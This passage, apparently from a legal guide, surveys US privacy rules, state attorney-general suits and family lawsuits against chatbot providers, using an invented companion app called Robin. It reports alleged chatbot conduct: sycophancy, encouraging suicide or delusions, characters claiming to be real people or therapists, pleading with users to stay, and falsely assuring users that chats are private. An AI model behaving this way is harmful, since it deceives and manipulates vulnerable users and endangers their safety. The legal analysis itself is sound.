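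The FTC has partly filled this gap by treating broken privacy promises as deception. In 2023 it alleged that BetterHelp, an online therapy service, had promised to keep clients' information private but shared some of it with companies such as Facebook and Snapchat for advertising. BetterHelp agreed to pay $7.8 million. Its clients talked with human therapists, but the same reasoning would apply to a chatbot provider that broke the same promise.

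The FTC also has a 2009 Health Breach Notification Rule. Companies that hold personal health records outside HIPAA must notify users, the FTC and sometimes the media after a breach, as Inside Privacy's *FTC Adopts Policy Statement on Privacy Breaches by Health Apps* explains. In 2021 the agency issued a policy statement that applied the rule to health apps, including those for sleep and mental health, and threatened fines of $43,792 per violation per day, according to CyberScoop.

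The FTC withdrew that statement on 9 September 2026. It called the statement "obsolete", according to MLex's *US FTC withdraws Health Breach Notification Rule policy statement* (2026), and said a 2024 update to the rule had superseded it, according to ASHE's *FTC rescinds policy statement extending breach notification rule to apps*. The updated rule is still in force, which limits the effect of the withdrawal. The rule expressly covers health apps outside HIPAA, according to the New York State Dental Association's *FTC Issues Updated Health Breach Notification Rule* (2024).

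The 2024 rule defines health services broadly enough to include online services that track sleep or mental health or provide other health-related tools. A wellness chatbot could meet that definition without making any medical claim. But the rule applies only to a record that can technically draw information from several sources. If Robin remembers only what users type, its provider can argue that the rule doesn't apply. That argument would fail if the app could also import sleep data from a smartwatch, even for users who never switched the feature on.

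If the rule does apply, the FTC counts unauthorised disclosures as breaches, as well as hacks, as the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz explains in *Final Changes to Health Breach Notification Rule*. The FTC had already taken this approach in earlier cases. GoodRx, a prescription discount service, paid a $1.5 million penalty, and the maker of the fertility app Premom settled allegations that it had passed sensitive health data to Google and another company, according to BenefitsPRO's *New FTC rule requires digital health apps to notify users* (2024). The example app could therefore have a notifiable breach if its advertising software disclosed to a marketing company that a user had discussed insomnia.

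The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) adds protection for children's data. It applies to services directed at children under 13 and to companies that actually know they are collecting a child's personal information. The company must notify a parent and obtain verifiable consent before collecting the information. If an 11-year-old enters her true age when she signs up for the example app, the provider cannot let her continue without taking these steps. If she mentions her age only to Robin, the provider could dispute that it had actual knowledge.

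State privacy laws add to these duties, although many exempt smaller companies. Washington's My Health My Data Act is especially relevant because it protects mental health information even when the company holding it is not a health care provider. A company needs consent to share such information and a signed authorisation to sell it, and users can sue over violations. The example app's provider should assume that many conversations with Robin contain such information.

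### Texas and Kentucky turn to companion chatbots

Texas was among the first states to treat emotional support from chatbots as a consumer protection issue. In August 2025 its attorney general, Ken Paxton, opened an investigation into Character.AI and Meta's chatbot-building tool, AI Studio. He suspected the companies of misleadingly marketing chatbots as mental health tools, and of implying that conversations were confidential when their terms let them log the conversations and use them for advertising. Both companies replied that they tell users they are talking to AI. It followed a December 2024 investigation into how Character.AI and other companies handled children's privacy and safety.

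Other attorneys general also began with warnings. Their national association wrote to technology companies in summer 2025 about protecting children, and again in December to demand policies against replies that encourage delusions, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbot Developers Brace for Impending Wave of State Regulation* (2026).

Kentucky filed the first state lawsuit against Character.AI in January 2026, suing Character Technologies and its founders in Franklin Circuit Court. Attorney General Russell Coleman alleges that the service "preys upon children's inability to distinguish between real and artificial 'friends'", according to the Kentucky Lantern's *Kentucky attorney general’s lawsuit says AI company ‘preys’ on youth* (2026).

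Kentucky's complaint against Character.AI alleges that its chatbots exposed children to sexual content, violence, drug use and self-harm, and that the company lacked effective age checks, parental controls and filters, according to State AG Report's *Kentucky AG Moves to Shut Down Unsafe AI Chats*. The state is suing under its consumer protection law and a data privacy law that took effect only days before the suit. CompliancePoint's *Kentucky AG Sues AI Chatbot Company* notes that Character.AI is marketed as interactive entertainment. The case therefore doesn't depend on a health claim.

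Kentucky is seeking penalties of at least $2,000 per violation and a court order barring further deceptive or unfair practices. According to Legal Reader, Character.AI responded that it was reviewing the allegations and had gone "much further than the law requires" by ending open-ended chat for minors. That restriction is relevant to whether a court needs to order changes now, but its effect depends on how well the company's age checks work. It doesn't address the claims about what children saw before November 2025.

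### Florida's suit against OpenAI

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in Highlands County on 1 June 2026. Four of the complaint's ten counts rely on the state's consumer protection act, and the others include negligence, defective design, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance. Florida seeks damages, civil penalties and orders barring OpenAI from misrepresenting ChatGPT's risks or collecting data from children under 13 without parental consent. It also seeks to hold Altman personally liable.

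The state alleges that OpenAI advertised ChatGPT as safe and reliable while knowing that it could give dangerous advice, encourage self-harm and foster compulsive use. It cites the death of Adam Raine and several acts of violence by people who had allegedly consulted ChatGPT.

Florida's evidence is uneven. The complaint cites the study by Fang and colleagues, which did not show that heavy use caused loneliness or dependence. It also cites Common Sense Media's 72% figure, which includes casual use of general chatbots. These sources show why an official might worry, but they are weak evidence that ChatGPT injured people in Florida.

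A deception claim doesn't require proof that ChatGPT caused an injury, so specific advertising statements matter. OpenAI told parents that "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default". Florida argues that parental controls do nothing until a family links its accounts, and that even then OpenAI alerts parents only in limited situations. OpenAI could reply that "helps" is not a guarantee and that other protections for teenagers are automatic. Florida also alleges that the free version has no age verification. That is hard to reconcile with the age estimation OpenAI introduced in January, although estimating an age is not the same as verifying it.

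More importantly for companions, Florida also alleges in its complaint that ChatGPT falsely represents itself as having human characteristics by using first-person pronouns, emotive language and similar features. If a court accepted this argument in full, almost every sentence Robin speaks could be deceptive. The argument is weak for the word "I", which reasonable people are used to seeing in software, but stronger for "I missed you today", because a user may know that Robin is AI and still believe that it has feelings.

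In its claim about children's data, Florida argues that violating COPPA, a federal law, is an unfair practice under state law. It says it is not bringing any federal claims, which probably makes it harder for OpenAI to move the case to federal court.

According to the Florida Attorney General, the state's prosecutors are also conducting a criminal investigation that began after they reviewed the ChatGPT logs of a gunman at Florida State University. WNYC's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over alleged safety lapses* reports that OpenAI has said in response to other lawsuits that it has "zero tolerance" for the use of its tools to assist violence.

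*Why Regulate Chatbots?* (Calvert, 2026) suggested in September that plaintiffs could use the suit as a model for cases against chatbot companies. Within six weeks, eight more states had sued OpenAI with similar claims.

### The October 2026 suits

By 12 June 2026, New York's attorney general, Letitia James, had served OpenAI with a subpoena on behalf of 42 states. She demanded records on advertising, user engagement, health data, sycophancy and the treatment of minors and older people, according to eWeek's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*. OpenAI told Bloomberg Law that it was cooperating (*OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General*, 2026).

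Eight states then sued on 14 October, each in its own courts. The complaints share lawyers and long identical passages, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). The suits show how widely officials share the concern, but not that eight independent investigations reached the same result.

The states mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded safety claims about a harmful product, especially to parents. As evidence, they cite replies that allegedly promoted violence or suicide, gave dangerous medical advice or encouraged delusions. They also cite the age rating OpenAI chose for its app, safeguards that users can easily get around and insiders' warnings about rushed testing.

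Two other allegations apply directly to AI companions. The states allege that OpenAI tried to manipulate users and make them dependent, and they cite sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence. They also accuse the company of collecting children's data without proper consent or adequate age checks.

| State | Court | Reported emphasis or additional claim |
|---|---|---|
| Arizona | Maricopa County Superior Court | ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from telling parents, authorities or friends |
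| Arkansas | Faulkner County Circuit Court | OpenAI misled residents about safety |
| Idaho | Ada County District Court | The shared allegations |
| Iowa | Polk County District Court | ChatGPT feigns compassion while preying on vulnerable people; a separate count concerns tests of autonomous agents |
| Kansas | Shawnee County District Court | The shared allegations |
| Montana | Lewis and Clark County District Court | A claim under state privacy law |
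| Nebraska | Buffalo County District Court | The shared allegations |
| West Virginia | Mason County Circuit Court | The shared allegations |

The eight states suing OpenAI want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026).

OpenAI replied that ChatGPT already has protections for children, who must be at least 13 and have a parent's permission. The company said that nearly nine in ten teenage users turn to it for learning, information, skills or productivity, and that teenagers average less than 15 minutes a day, according to *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026). Those figures suggest that most teenagers do not use ChatGPT as a companion, but they reveal little about the minority who do, because a low average can conceal a small group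 who talk to it for hours every night.

OpenAI also said it wanted policies for the whole AI industry, "not just one company". This argument has some merit, since all eight suits are against OpenAI and an order against it would not bind the maker of a small companion app. Still, Levy notes that Meta quickly urged competitors to adopt similar measures after agreeing in August to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety on social media.

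The states' lawyers may have a financial interest in a large settlement. In April, Iowa's attorney general asked permission to hire the law firm Kibler Fowler & Cave for the OpenAI case on a contingent fee, according to the office's *Retention of Special Counsel* (2026). The firm's pay would depend on how much the state recovers. A contingent fee lets a state pursue a case against a wealthy company at little initial cost, but it also gives the firm a reason to value money over better safeguards, which bring it no fee.

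Texas followed on 23 October with its own suit against OpenAI and Altman. The state alleges that ChatGPT often gives harmful advice and is addictive to children, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*. No court has yet tested these allegations or those in the other complaints. OpenAI may raise defences based on free speech or federal law.

### The example app's store listing and privacy notice

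The statements below are invented. The first seven come from the example app's app store page, and the rest from its privacy notice. Whether a statement is deceptive depends on the facts behind it, so the table gives facts that would make each one deceptive.

| Statement | What could make it deceptive | Safer approach |
|---|---|---|
| "A safe space to talk, day or night." | The provider has not tested Robin's crisis responses, or knows that they fail in long conversations. | Describe the tests, and say that Robin can miss signs of danger. |
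| "Robin truly cares about you." | Robin is software, and the provider has no evidence that it cares about anyone. | "Robin is AI designed for friendly conversation." |
| "Feel less lonely in seven days." | No good study of this app supports the promise. | Remove it until a controlled trial supports it. |
| "Created with psychologists." | One psychologist read a draft of Robin's instructions. | State what the psychologists did. |
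| "For adults only." | The provider knows that children use the app and does little to stop them. | Keep the age limit, enforce it and explain how. |
| "'Robin saved my marriage.' Dana, 34" | Dana does not exist, or received an undisclosed payment. | Use genuine reviews and disclose any payment. |
| "Cancel any time." | The cancel button is hard to find, or Robin pleads with users who try to leave. | Let users cancel in a few taps, without Robin's involvement. |
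| "Your conversations stay between you and Robin." | The provider sends every message to its model supplier, and employees read some of them. | Name each kind of recipient and the reason for sharing. |
| "We never sell your data." | Advertising software sends user details to another company, even if no money changes hands. | Remove the software, then promise not to share chats or identities with advertisers. |
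| "We do not collect health information." | Users describe insomnia and low mood, and the app records crises. | Acknowledge that chats can reveal health information, and explain how the company protects it. |
| "Delete your account and everything disappears." | Backups or the model supplier's copies remain. | Give the deletion period for each copy. |
| "HIPAA-compliant." | Users think a health privacy law protects them when it does not apply to the app. | Remove it. |

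"Your conversations stay between you and Robin" is probably the most dangerous line. It is false for any app that sends messages to an outside language model, and it could persuade users to reveal something they would otherwise keep private. An accurate explanation on page nine of the privacy notice won't correct the false impression, because officials consider the overall impression a reasonable reader would get.

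The promise of relief from loneliness is also hard to defend. The provider could cite the one-week study by De Freitas and colleagues, but that study tested another product in short, fixed sessions and provides little evidence about unlimited nightly chats with Robin.

A careful listing will not be enough if Robin's replies promise something different. Suppose a user asks, "Is this just between us?" and Robin answers, "Only you and me." An attorney general could treat that reply as the provider's own statement, because the provider chose to sell software that can produce it, even though it never wrote the sentence. The provider should therefore add questions about privacy, feelings and safety to its regular tests of Robin, and check the answers against the facts.

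## Lawsuits by users and families after harm

People who believe a chatbot injured them or contributed to a relative's death can sue the provider for compensation. They rely mainly on tort law, the law of civil wrongs, which applies whether or not the provider made a medical claim. Most of these suits are against OpenAI or the maker of Character.AI, and courts have resolved few of the legal questions they raise.

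### What a plaintiff must prove

The rules differ between states. In California, where families have filed most of the cases against OpenAI, there are four main claims:

- **Design defect.** The plaintiff must show that the product's design was a substantial factor in causing the harm. The design is defective if the product was less safe than an ordinary user would expect, or if its risks outweighed its benefits. Liability is strict, so the plaintiff need not prove carelessness.
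- **Failure to warn.** The plaintiff must show that the company knew or could have known of a risk that ordinary users would not recognise, and that the lack of an adequate warning contributed to the harm.
- **Negligence.** The plaintiff must show that the company owed a duty of care, failed to act with reasonable care and caused harm as a result.
- **Wrongful death.** Close relatives can claim for their own losses if a wrong such as negligence caused the death. A separate survival claim covers losses that the person suffered before dying.

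If Robin begged distressed users to keep talking, a plaintiff could call that a design defect. If the provider knew that Robin missed signs of danger in long conversations and told nobody, the plaintiff could also claim failure to warn. If the provider had never tested Robin's crisis responses, she could claim negligence. For each claim, she would have to show that the fault caused her injury.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

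Megan Garcia sued in the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida after the suicide of her son, Sewell Setzer. In the court's *Order* of 20 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway decided which claims could continue. At that stage she had to treat Garcia's allegations as true, so the order contains no findings about what happened.

According to the allegations, Sewell downloaded Character.AI in April 2023, when he was 14 and the app was rated 12 and over. One character he talked to claimed to be a licensed therapist, but he mostly used characters based on *Game of Thrones*. Some of those conversations were romantic or sexual. Within a few months he had become withdrawn and left his school basketball team. He later began paying $9.99 a month for the premium version. A therapist who did not know about the app diagnosed him with anxiety and a mood disorder, and blamed social media.

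Sewell's parents took away his phone in February 2024. Five days later he found the phone and wrote to one of the characters about coming home to it. The character encouraged him, and he died soon afterwards. Those last messages did not mention death or self-harm, so a filter that searched only for explicit language would probably have missed them.

Garcia sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google, which had rehired the founders in 2024 as part of a $2.7 billion licensing deal.

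| Issue | Ruling | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Product liability | Allowed in part | The app is a product where the claim concerns its design and not the ideas expressed in it. |
| Free speech defence | Undecided | The defendants had not explained why a language model's output is speech. |
| Negligence | Allowed | Releasing the app allegedly created a foreseeable risk that the defendants could control. |
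| Failure to warn | Allowed | Garcia said she would have stopped Sewell using the app if she had known the dangers. |
| Negligence based on a child protection statute | Allowed | Neither side had properly argued whether the chats counted as simulated sexual activity. |
| Deceptive practices | Allowed | Characters allegedly insisted that they were real people, and Sewell believed it. |
| Unjust enrichment | Allowed | Access to the app may not have been adequate payment for Sewell's data. |
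| Intentional infliction of emotional distress | Dismissed | The alleged conduct was not outrageous enough under Florida law, and the defendants had not directed it at Garcia. |
| Google's liability | Allowed | Google allegedly contributed essential technology and knew of its dangers. |
| The founders' liability | Postponed | Garcia could first gather evidence on whether the court had power over them. |

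#### Whether software is a product

Courts generally do not treat words or ideas as products. Judge Conway therefore separated Garcia's complaints about what the characters wrote from her complaints about the app's design, such as its lack of age checks and the characters' human mannerisms. She reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects. She also relied on an earlier Florida ruling that the Lyft app was a product, in a case where the app had allegedly distracted a driver who then hit someone.

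This distinction is hard to apply to a language model. If Robin writes "Please stay", the provider can argue that the sentence is expression, while the plaintiff can argue that the provider trained or instructed the software to produce it. A plaintiff can more easily challenge missing age checks because they involve no message.

#### Whether the output is speech

The defendants argued that the First Amendment protects users' right to receive the characters' words. Judge Conway accepted that Character Technologies could assert its users' rights, but she asked how a chatbot resembles protected media such as video games. She cited a question from Supreme Court Justice Amy Coney Barrett about whether a human makes an expressive choice when a company leaves a decision to AI. She was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech" at that stage, but she also did not hold that it is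 unprotected.

FIRE, a free speech organisation, calls the ruling's First Amendment analysis "cursory" on its case page for *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*. AEI, a US think tank, notes that many precedents support the defendants. Courts have repeatedly dismissed claims that films, games or other media led a minor to suicide or homicide. But people made those works, and the ruling leaves open whether chatbot output should be treated differently.

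Goldman warns in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that early wins like Garcia's may give other plaintiffs "false hope". The warning is reasonable, because Garcia had not yet had to prove anything.

#### The settlement

Google and Character.AI settled with Garcia in January 2026, and with families in Texas, Colorado and New York. They did not publish the terms. Settlements are private agreements, so these set no precedent. Judge Conway's order does not bind other courts either, and because Garcia settled, no appeal court will review it.

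### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine died in April 2025, aged 16, and his parents sued OpenAI and Sam Altman that August. MLex's *Artificial Intelligence* lists claims for defective design, failure to warn, wrongful death and violation of California's Unfair Competition Law. In the *First Amended Complaint*, written by the family's lawyers at Edelson PC, the parents sue both for themselves and as Adam's successors.

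Adam first used ChatGPT for schoolwork. According to the complaint, it later became his "confidant and therapist" (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*). The family says OpenAI could detect and stop dangerous conversations, as it did with requests for copyrighted material, but let Adam's continue. They allege its systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content. In the amended complaint, they add that OpenAI had relaxed its rules on conversations about suicide before he died.

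In November 2025, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. It said the full chat history showed that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and it said he had suicidal thoughts before he began using ChatGPT. It also argued that he had broken its terms of use, which required minors to have a parent's permission and prohibited users from bypassing safeguards.

The terms of use are a weak defence on their own, because product liability in California covers foreseeable misuse and a company can foresee that some teenagers will ignore the terms. The referrals are better evidence for OpenAI, but their value depends on what ChatGPT wrote next. If it gave Adam a hotline number and then resumed a harmful conversation, a jury could see the many referrals as proof that OpenAI's software had detected the danger.

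#### Proving causation

Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts suggest that his death had other causes, but his parents do not have to prove that ChatGPT was the only one. They must show that a defect in ChatGPT or carelessness by OpenAI was a substantial factor. OpenAI can also argue that suicide was an independent act for which it is not legally responsible. His parents would answer that the risk was foreseeable, especially after so many flagged messages.

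Chat records can show what a chatbot wrote, but not what would have happened if it had answered differently. Studies of average users, such as the one by Fang and colleagues, cannot show that for a particular person either.

Comparing a user's conversations before and after a software change may help show whether a chatbot contributed to harm. The parents of Zane Shamblin, who died aged 23, attribute his mental illness and suicide to ChatGPT after its upgrade to the GPT-4o model, according to McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025). If his conversations became more harmful immediately after the upgrade, that would support their case, but they would still have to rule out other changes in his life at the time.

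### Section 230

OpenAI also invoked Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act in its defence against the Raines. This 1996 federal law prevents courts from treating an online service as the "publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided. It protects a social network from many claims over its users' posts. But it does not protect a company from claims over information that the company helped create or develop, even in part.

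A chatbot provider could argue that Section 230 protects it because its model only recombines text other people wrote, in response to the user's prompts. This argument is difficult because nobody else wrote the particular reply. Character.AI might have a slightly better argument for characters its users designed, but Garcia alleged that even these rely primarily on the company's programming and training data. The order in her case does not discuss Section 230.

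Social media cases suggest that the Section 230 defence has limits. *Social Media Apps Must Face Jury After Section 230 Loss* (Atkins, 2025) reports that in November 2025 a California judge again refused to end claims that platforms had harmed young people's mental health, and sent three cases to trial. Chatbot providers seem to have a weaker claim to protection than those platforms because their own software generates the harmful text.

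### The coordinated cases

The San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026), dated 3 February, brought together twelve California cases against OpenAI, including the Raines'. Coordination lets one judge manage shared evidence and legal questions, but each plaintiff must still prove an individual injury. The Raines opposed coordination, which OpenAI supported. Delay may have been one of the family's concerns, since the order also paused all twelve cases until a coordinating judge was assigned.

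The group of coordinated cases had grown to 33 by 1 December 2026, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The Focal is a small local outlet, and its count excludes the at least ten cases that families and users have filed in federal court. No verdict or trial date had been reported in the coordinated cases.

#### Suicide

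Seven suits filed in November 2025 involved six adults and one teenager, four of whom had died by suicide. The suits allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o despite internal warnings that it was sycophantic and manipulative (Fortune, 2025). The four who died were aged 17, 23, 26 and 48 (The Volokh Conspiracy, *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). Laws that protect only minors would not have covered the three adults who died.

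The family of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, sued in October 2026. His father told KQED that ChatGPT had led Mathias to believe a person of his character was bound to suffer (*Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom*). The words "eudaimonia", a Greek term for a life well lived, and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions. A crisis filter would not be expected to flag either word. The family may therefore have to show that the conversations were harmful as a whole, which is harder than pointing to one dangerous reply.

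#### Delusion and mental illness

Other plaintiffs survived but say that ChatGPT made them lose touch with reality. In the petition for coordination, the plaintiffs blame features that reinforce one another: memory for intimate details, a human-like manner, sycophancy, constant availability and pressure to continue the conversation. The example app has at least three of these features.

In July 2026 a California man with bipolar disorder sued over his suicide attempt, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his manic thinking (Carroll, 2026, *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man's suicide attempt*). Causation is difficult to prove because bipolar disorder can cause mania on its own. He would need to show that the conversations worsened or prolonged an episode.

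#### Violence towards others

Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in Connecticut in August 2025. Her estate alleges in a state lawsuit that ChatGPT intensified his paranoid delusions and helped direct them at her (Fortune, 2025). His own estate brought a separate federal suit over his suicide. The judge refused OpenAI's request to dismiss or pause the federal suit in favour of the state case, citing "substantial doubt" that the state case would resolve every issue (Daily Journal, 2026).

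Families of victims of a February 2026 school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, filed seven federal suits alleging that OpenAI had flagged the shooter's account for "gun violence activity and planning" but did not tell the authorities (Michigan Public, 2026). In a Florida case over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). The flagged account makes it harder for OpenAI to argue that it could not have known in the Tumbler Ridge cases, but the families must still persuade a court that a chatbot company has a duty to protect strangers from its users.

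#### Physical harm from advice

The parents of Samuel Nelson, a 19-year-old student who died of an accidental overdose, allege that ChatGPT acted as a "drug coach" (Daily Journal's *Parents sue OpenAI, claim ChatGPT encouraged drug use* (2026)). A Florida pastor says that inaccurate medical advice from ChatGPT, often mixed with spiritual guidance, led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism (Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*). A companion provider could face a similar claim if its chatbot moved from offering sympathy to giving medical advice.

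Private suits can also concern data. Bernard and Hendrix report that on 13 October 2026 a mother and her two children filed a proposed class action over OpenAI's acquisition of children's data.

### Damages under California's SB 243

California's companion chatbot law gives plaintiffs a more direct claim. An injured user can seek a court order, legal fees, and either actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. The law took effect too late for the families of Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine to rely on it.

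Suppose a California man tells Robin on four evenings that he wants to die. The provider has no crisis protocol, and Robin changes the subject each time. He later makes a suicide attempt and needs hospital treatment. His award would depend on his losses and on how the court counts violations:

| Proven losses | Four violations | One violation |
|---|---|---|
| $2,500 | $4,000, because 4 × $1,000 exceeds his losses | $2,500 |
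| $30,000 | $30,000 | $30,000 |

The statute does not specify how to count violations. The man could argue that each unsafe conversation was a violation, while the provider could argue that it committed only one by failing to maintain a protocol. He does not receive both amounts, so with losses of $30,000 the count makes no difference.

Legal fees may exceed the damages. If the plaintiff's lawyers reasonably spent 200 hours at $500 an hour, the provider could owe another $100,000. If providers didn't have to pay these fees, few lawyers would take a case worth $4,000.

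A plaintiff might have no claim under SB 243 if the provider had a sound protocol that failed once, because the law requires providers to maintain a protocol but not to guarantee that it always works. The plaintiff could still sue for negligence or a design defect. SB 243 expressly leaves a provider's other legal duties in place, so complying with it is not a complete defence.

### Using a broken statute to prove negligence

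A plaintiff can also use the breach of a safety law to help prove negligence, a doctrine called negligence per se. In California, a court presumes that the defendant was careless if:

1. the defendant broke a statute or regulation;
2. the breach caused the injury;
3. the law was meant to prevent that kind of injury;
4. the injured person belongs to the group the law protects.

The man in the example could easily meet the first, third and fourth conditions, because SB 243 requires a crisis protocol to prevent suicide and self-harm among users. Causation would remain in dispute. The provider could also rebut the presumption by showing that it did what a reasonable company trying to obey the law would have done.

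Four of the first eight coordinated cases rely on negligence per se, according to The Volokh Conspiracy. The plaintiffs' petition cites California's criminal laws on involuntary manslaughter and assisting suicide. Those laws were written for human conduct, so they fit a chatbot less well than a law that specifies what a chatbot provider must do.

The doctrine can also give some force to statutes that only an attorney general can enforce, depending on the state and the statute's wording. Since January 2026, California has barred defendants who developed or used an AI system from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously.

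### Lawsuits compared with statutes

Lawsuits can uncover much more than appears in the annual reports that chatbot laws require. In discovery, when each side must hand over evidence, plaintiffs can demand internal messages and question employees under oath. The plaintiffs in San Francisco expect to examine terabytes of data. A report to California's Office of Suicide Prevention includes the number of crisis referrals, but it would not show whether an engineer had warned about a dangerous feature.

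Lawsuits also compensate the people harmed, whereas penalties under New York's first companion law go to a state fund. Tort law can apply even to a product that meets no statutory definition of a companion chatbot.

But a settlement can keep much of this evidence from the public. Garcia's case ended without a trial, so nobody tested her allegations about Google's internal warnings in open court. A family may have good reasons to settle privately, including money, privacy and an end to years of litigation, but other users lose information that might have protected them.

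Most suits also begin only after someone has been badly hurt, though courts can occasionally act sooner. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had fuelled her former boyfriend's delusions about her and that he had already used it to harass her. The following week a judge ordered the company to keep his account locked for several weeks, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026).

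It is hard to tell how much the suits have changed companies' behaviour. OpenAI introduced parental controls a month after the Raines sued, and Character.AI ended open-ended chat for minors while Garcia's case was pending, but regulators and legislators were also pressing both companies in those months.

Statutes are better than lawsuits at preventing harm and at addressing harms too small to sue over, such as mild dependence. Lawsuits are better at revealing what a company knew and at compensating serious injury. A law like SB 243 has some of the advantages of both, because it sets a duty in advance and lets injured users sue to enforce it. Bloomberg Government reports that consumer groups want to go further with a model bill that would classify chatbots as products and create liability standards. That classification would settle one of the main disputes in Garcia's case, but legislators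 would also need to limit secret settlements if they want safety evidence to reach the public.

### Records that would matter if the example app were sued

If the man in the SB 243 example sued, both sides would need to reconstruct what Robin wrote, what the provider knew and what else was happening in the man's life.

| Record | What it could help to prove |
|---|---|
| Complete conversations with dates and times | Whether Robin encouraged him, ignored him or directed him to help |
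| The model version, Robin's instructions and its stored memories on each date | Whether an update changed Robin's behaviour, and what the app had stored about his condition |
| Crisis detection logs | Whether the software recognised the danger and what happened next |
| Safety tests, failures and corrections | Whether the provider took reasonable care |
| Internal messages and risk assessments | Whether staff considered a safer design, and why the company rejected it |
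| Complaints from other users | Whether the provider knew of similar failures |
| Engagement targets and experiments | Whether it accepted a known risk to keep people talking |
| Past versions of warnings and advertisements | What it had told him about Robin's limits |
| The contract with the model supplier | Who could have corrected the fault, and who must pay |
| His medical records and other online activity | Whether something else could explain the harm |

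Test records support the provider's defence if it found that Robin failed in long conversations, corrected the fault and repeated the test. If the provider found the fault and did nothing, the records may be the plaintiff's best evidence. Avoiding tests is also risky, because a jury could regard that as careless.

Once the provider reasonably expects a lawsuit, it must suspend automatic deletion of relevant records. This could conflict with a promise to erase users' conversations when they close their accounts, so the privacy notice should mention the exception. The provider should keep the records of the user concerned and any others relevant to the dispute, but not every customer's conversations indefinitely.

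Users and families should also preserve evidence by keeping the phone, exporting the conversations if the app allows it, and saving any emails or notifications before closing the account.

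## Whether free speech or federal law can override the state rules

A provider's two main arguments against a state chatbot law are that it violates the First Amendment, which protects free speech, and that federal law preempts it. By early December 2026 no reported lawsuit had challenged a companion chatbot law on either ground. The closest cases concern social media, and NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Meta, brought most of them.

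In September 2026 a federal judge refused xAI's request to block Minnesota's ban on "nudification" technology, finding that the balance of equities strongly favoured the state, according to Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'*. A judge might defer less to a state that restricts ordinary conversation.

### How courts test a law that affects speech

The outcome of a free speech case often depends on how strictly the court examines the law:

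- **Content-based restrictions** apply because of what someone says. They usually face strict scrutiny, under which the state must show a compelling interest and use the least restrictive way to serve it. Few laws survive.
- **Content-neutral rules** apply whatever the message. Under intermediate scrutiny, the state needs an important interest and may not burden much more speech than necessary.
- **Compelled disclosures** force someone to speak and often face strict scrutiny too. But a state may require a business to give purely factual and uncontroversial information about its service if the duty is reasonable and not too burdensome.

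These tests matter only if the law affects speech, and the judge in Garcia's case did not decide whether a chatbot's output is speech. Providers will rely on two Supreme Court decisions. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors and held that a new medium receives the same protection as older ones. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Court treated a platform's choices about which posts to display as expression.

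*Moody* did not settle whether feeds that respond only to users' behaviour are protected speech. *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in August 2026 a California judge held that personalised feeds for minors are a "mirror" of users' own interests and not protected speech. The comparison fits a chatbot like Robin poorly because Robin writes new sentences instead of selecting other people's posts, although no human editor chooses those sentences.

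*Moody* also makes it harder to overturn a whole statute. The challenger must show that the law's unconstitutional applications substantially outweigh its constitutional ones. A company may therefore do better by challenging one duty as it applies to its own product.

### The AI disclosure

"You are talking to AI" is a factual statement that nobody disputes, so it probably qualifies for the lenient test. A requirement to repeat it frequently is easier to challenge because the benefit of repetition is unproven.

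Warnings about harm are legally riskier for states. In November 2025 a federal judge granted NetChoice an injunction against a Colorado law that required social media companies to tell minors about the supposed health effects of their platforms, finding that the law probably failed strict scrutiny (Mealey's, *Colo. Federal Judge Grants NetChoice Injunctive Relief In Social Media Law Dispute*, 2025). Colorado has appealed. NetChoice has since sued Minnesota and New York over similar warnings, filing the New York suit on 13 November 2026. Foster (2026), in *NetChoice Sues New York*, objects that New York would turn websites into mouthpieces for the state.

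California's companion law requires a milder statement of this kind, a notice that companion chatbots may not be suitable for some minors. A provider could call that a contested opinion, although the word "may" makes the requirement easier to defend.

### The crisis protocol

A duty to show a hotline number is also a compelled disclosure, but the information is factual and few state interests are stronger than preventing deaths. A provider might cite *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), in which the Supreme Court sided with pregnancy centres that objected to a notice about state-funded services, including abortion. Those centres opposed abortion on principle, and a chatbot company is very unlikely to have a similar objection to the 988 hotline.

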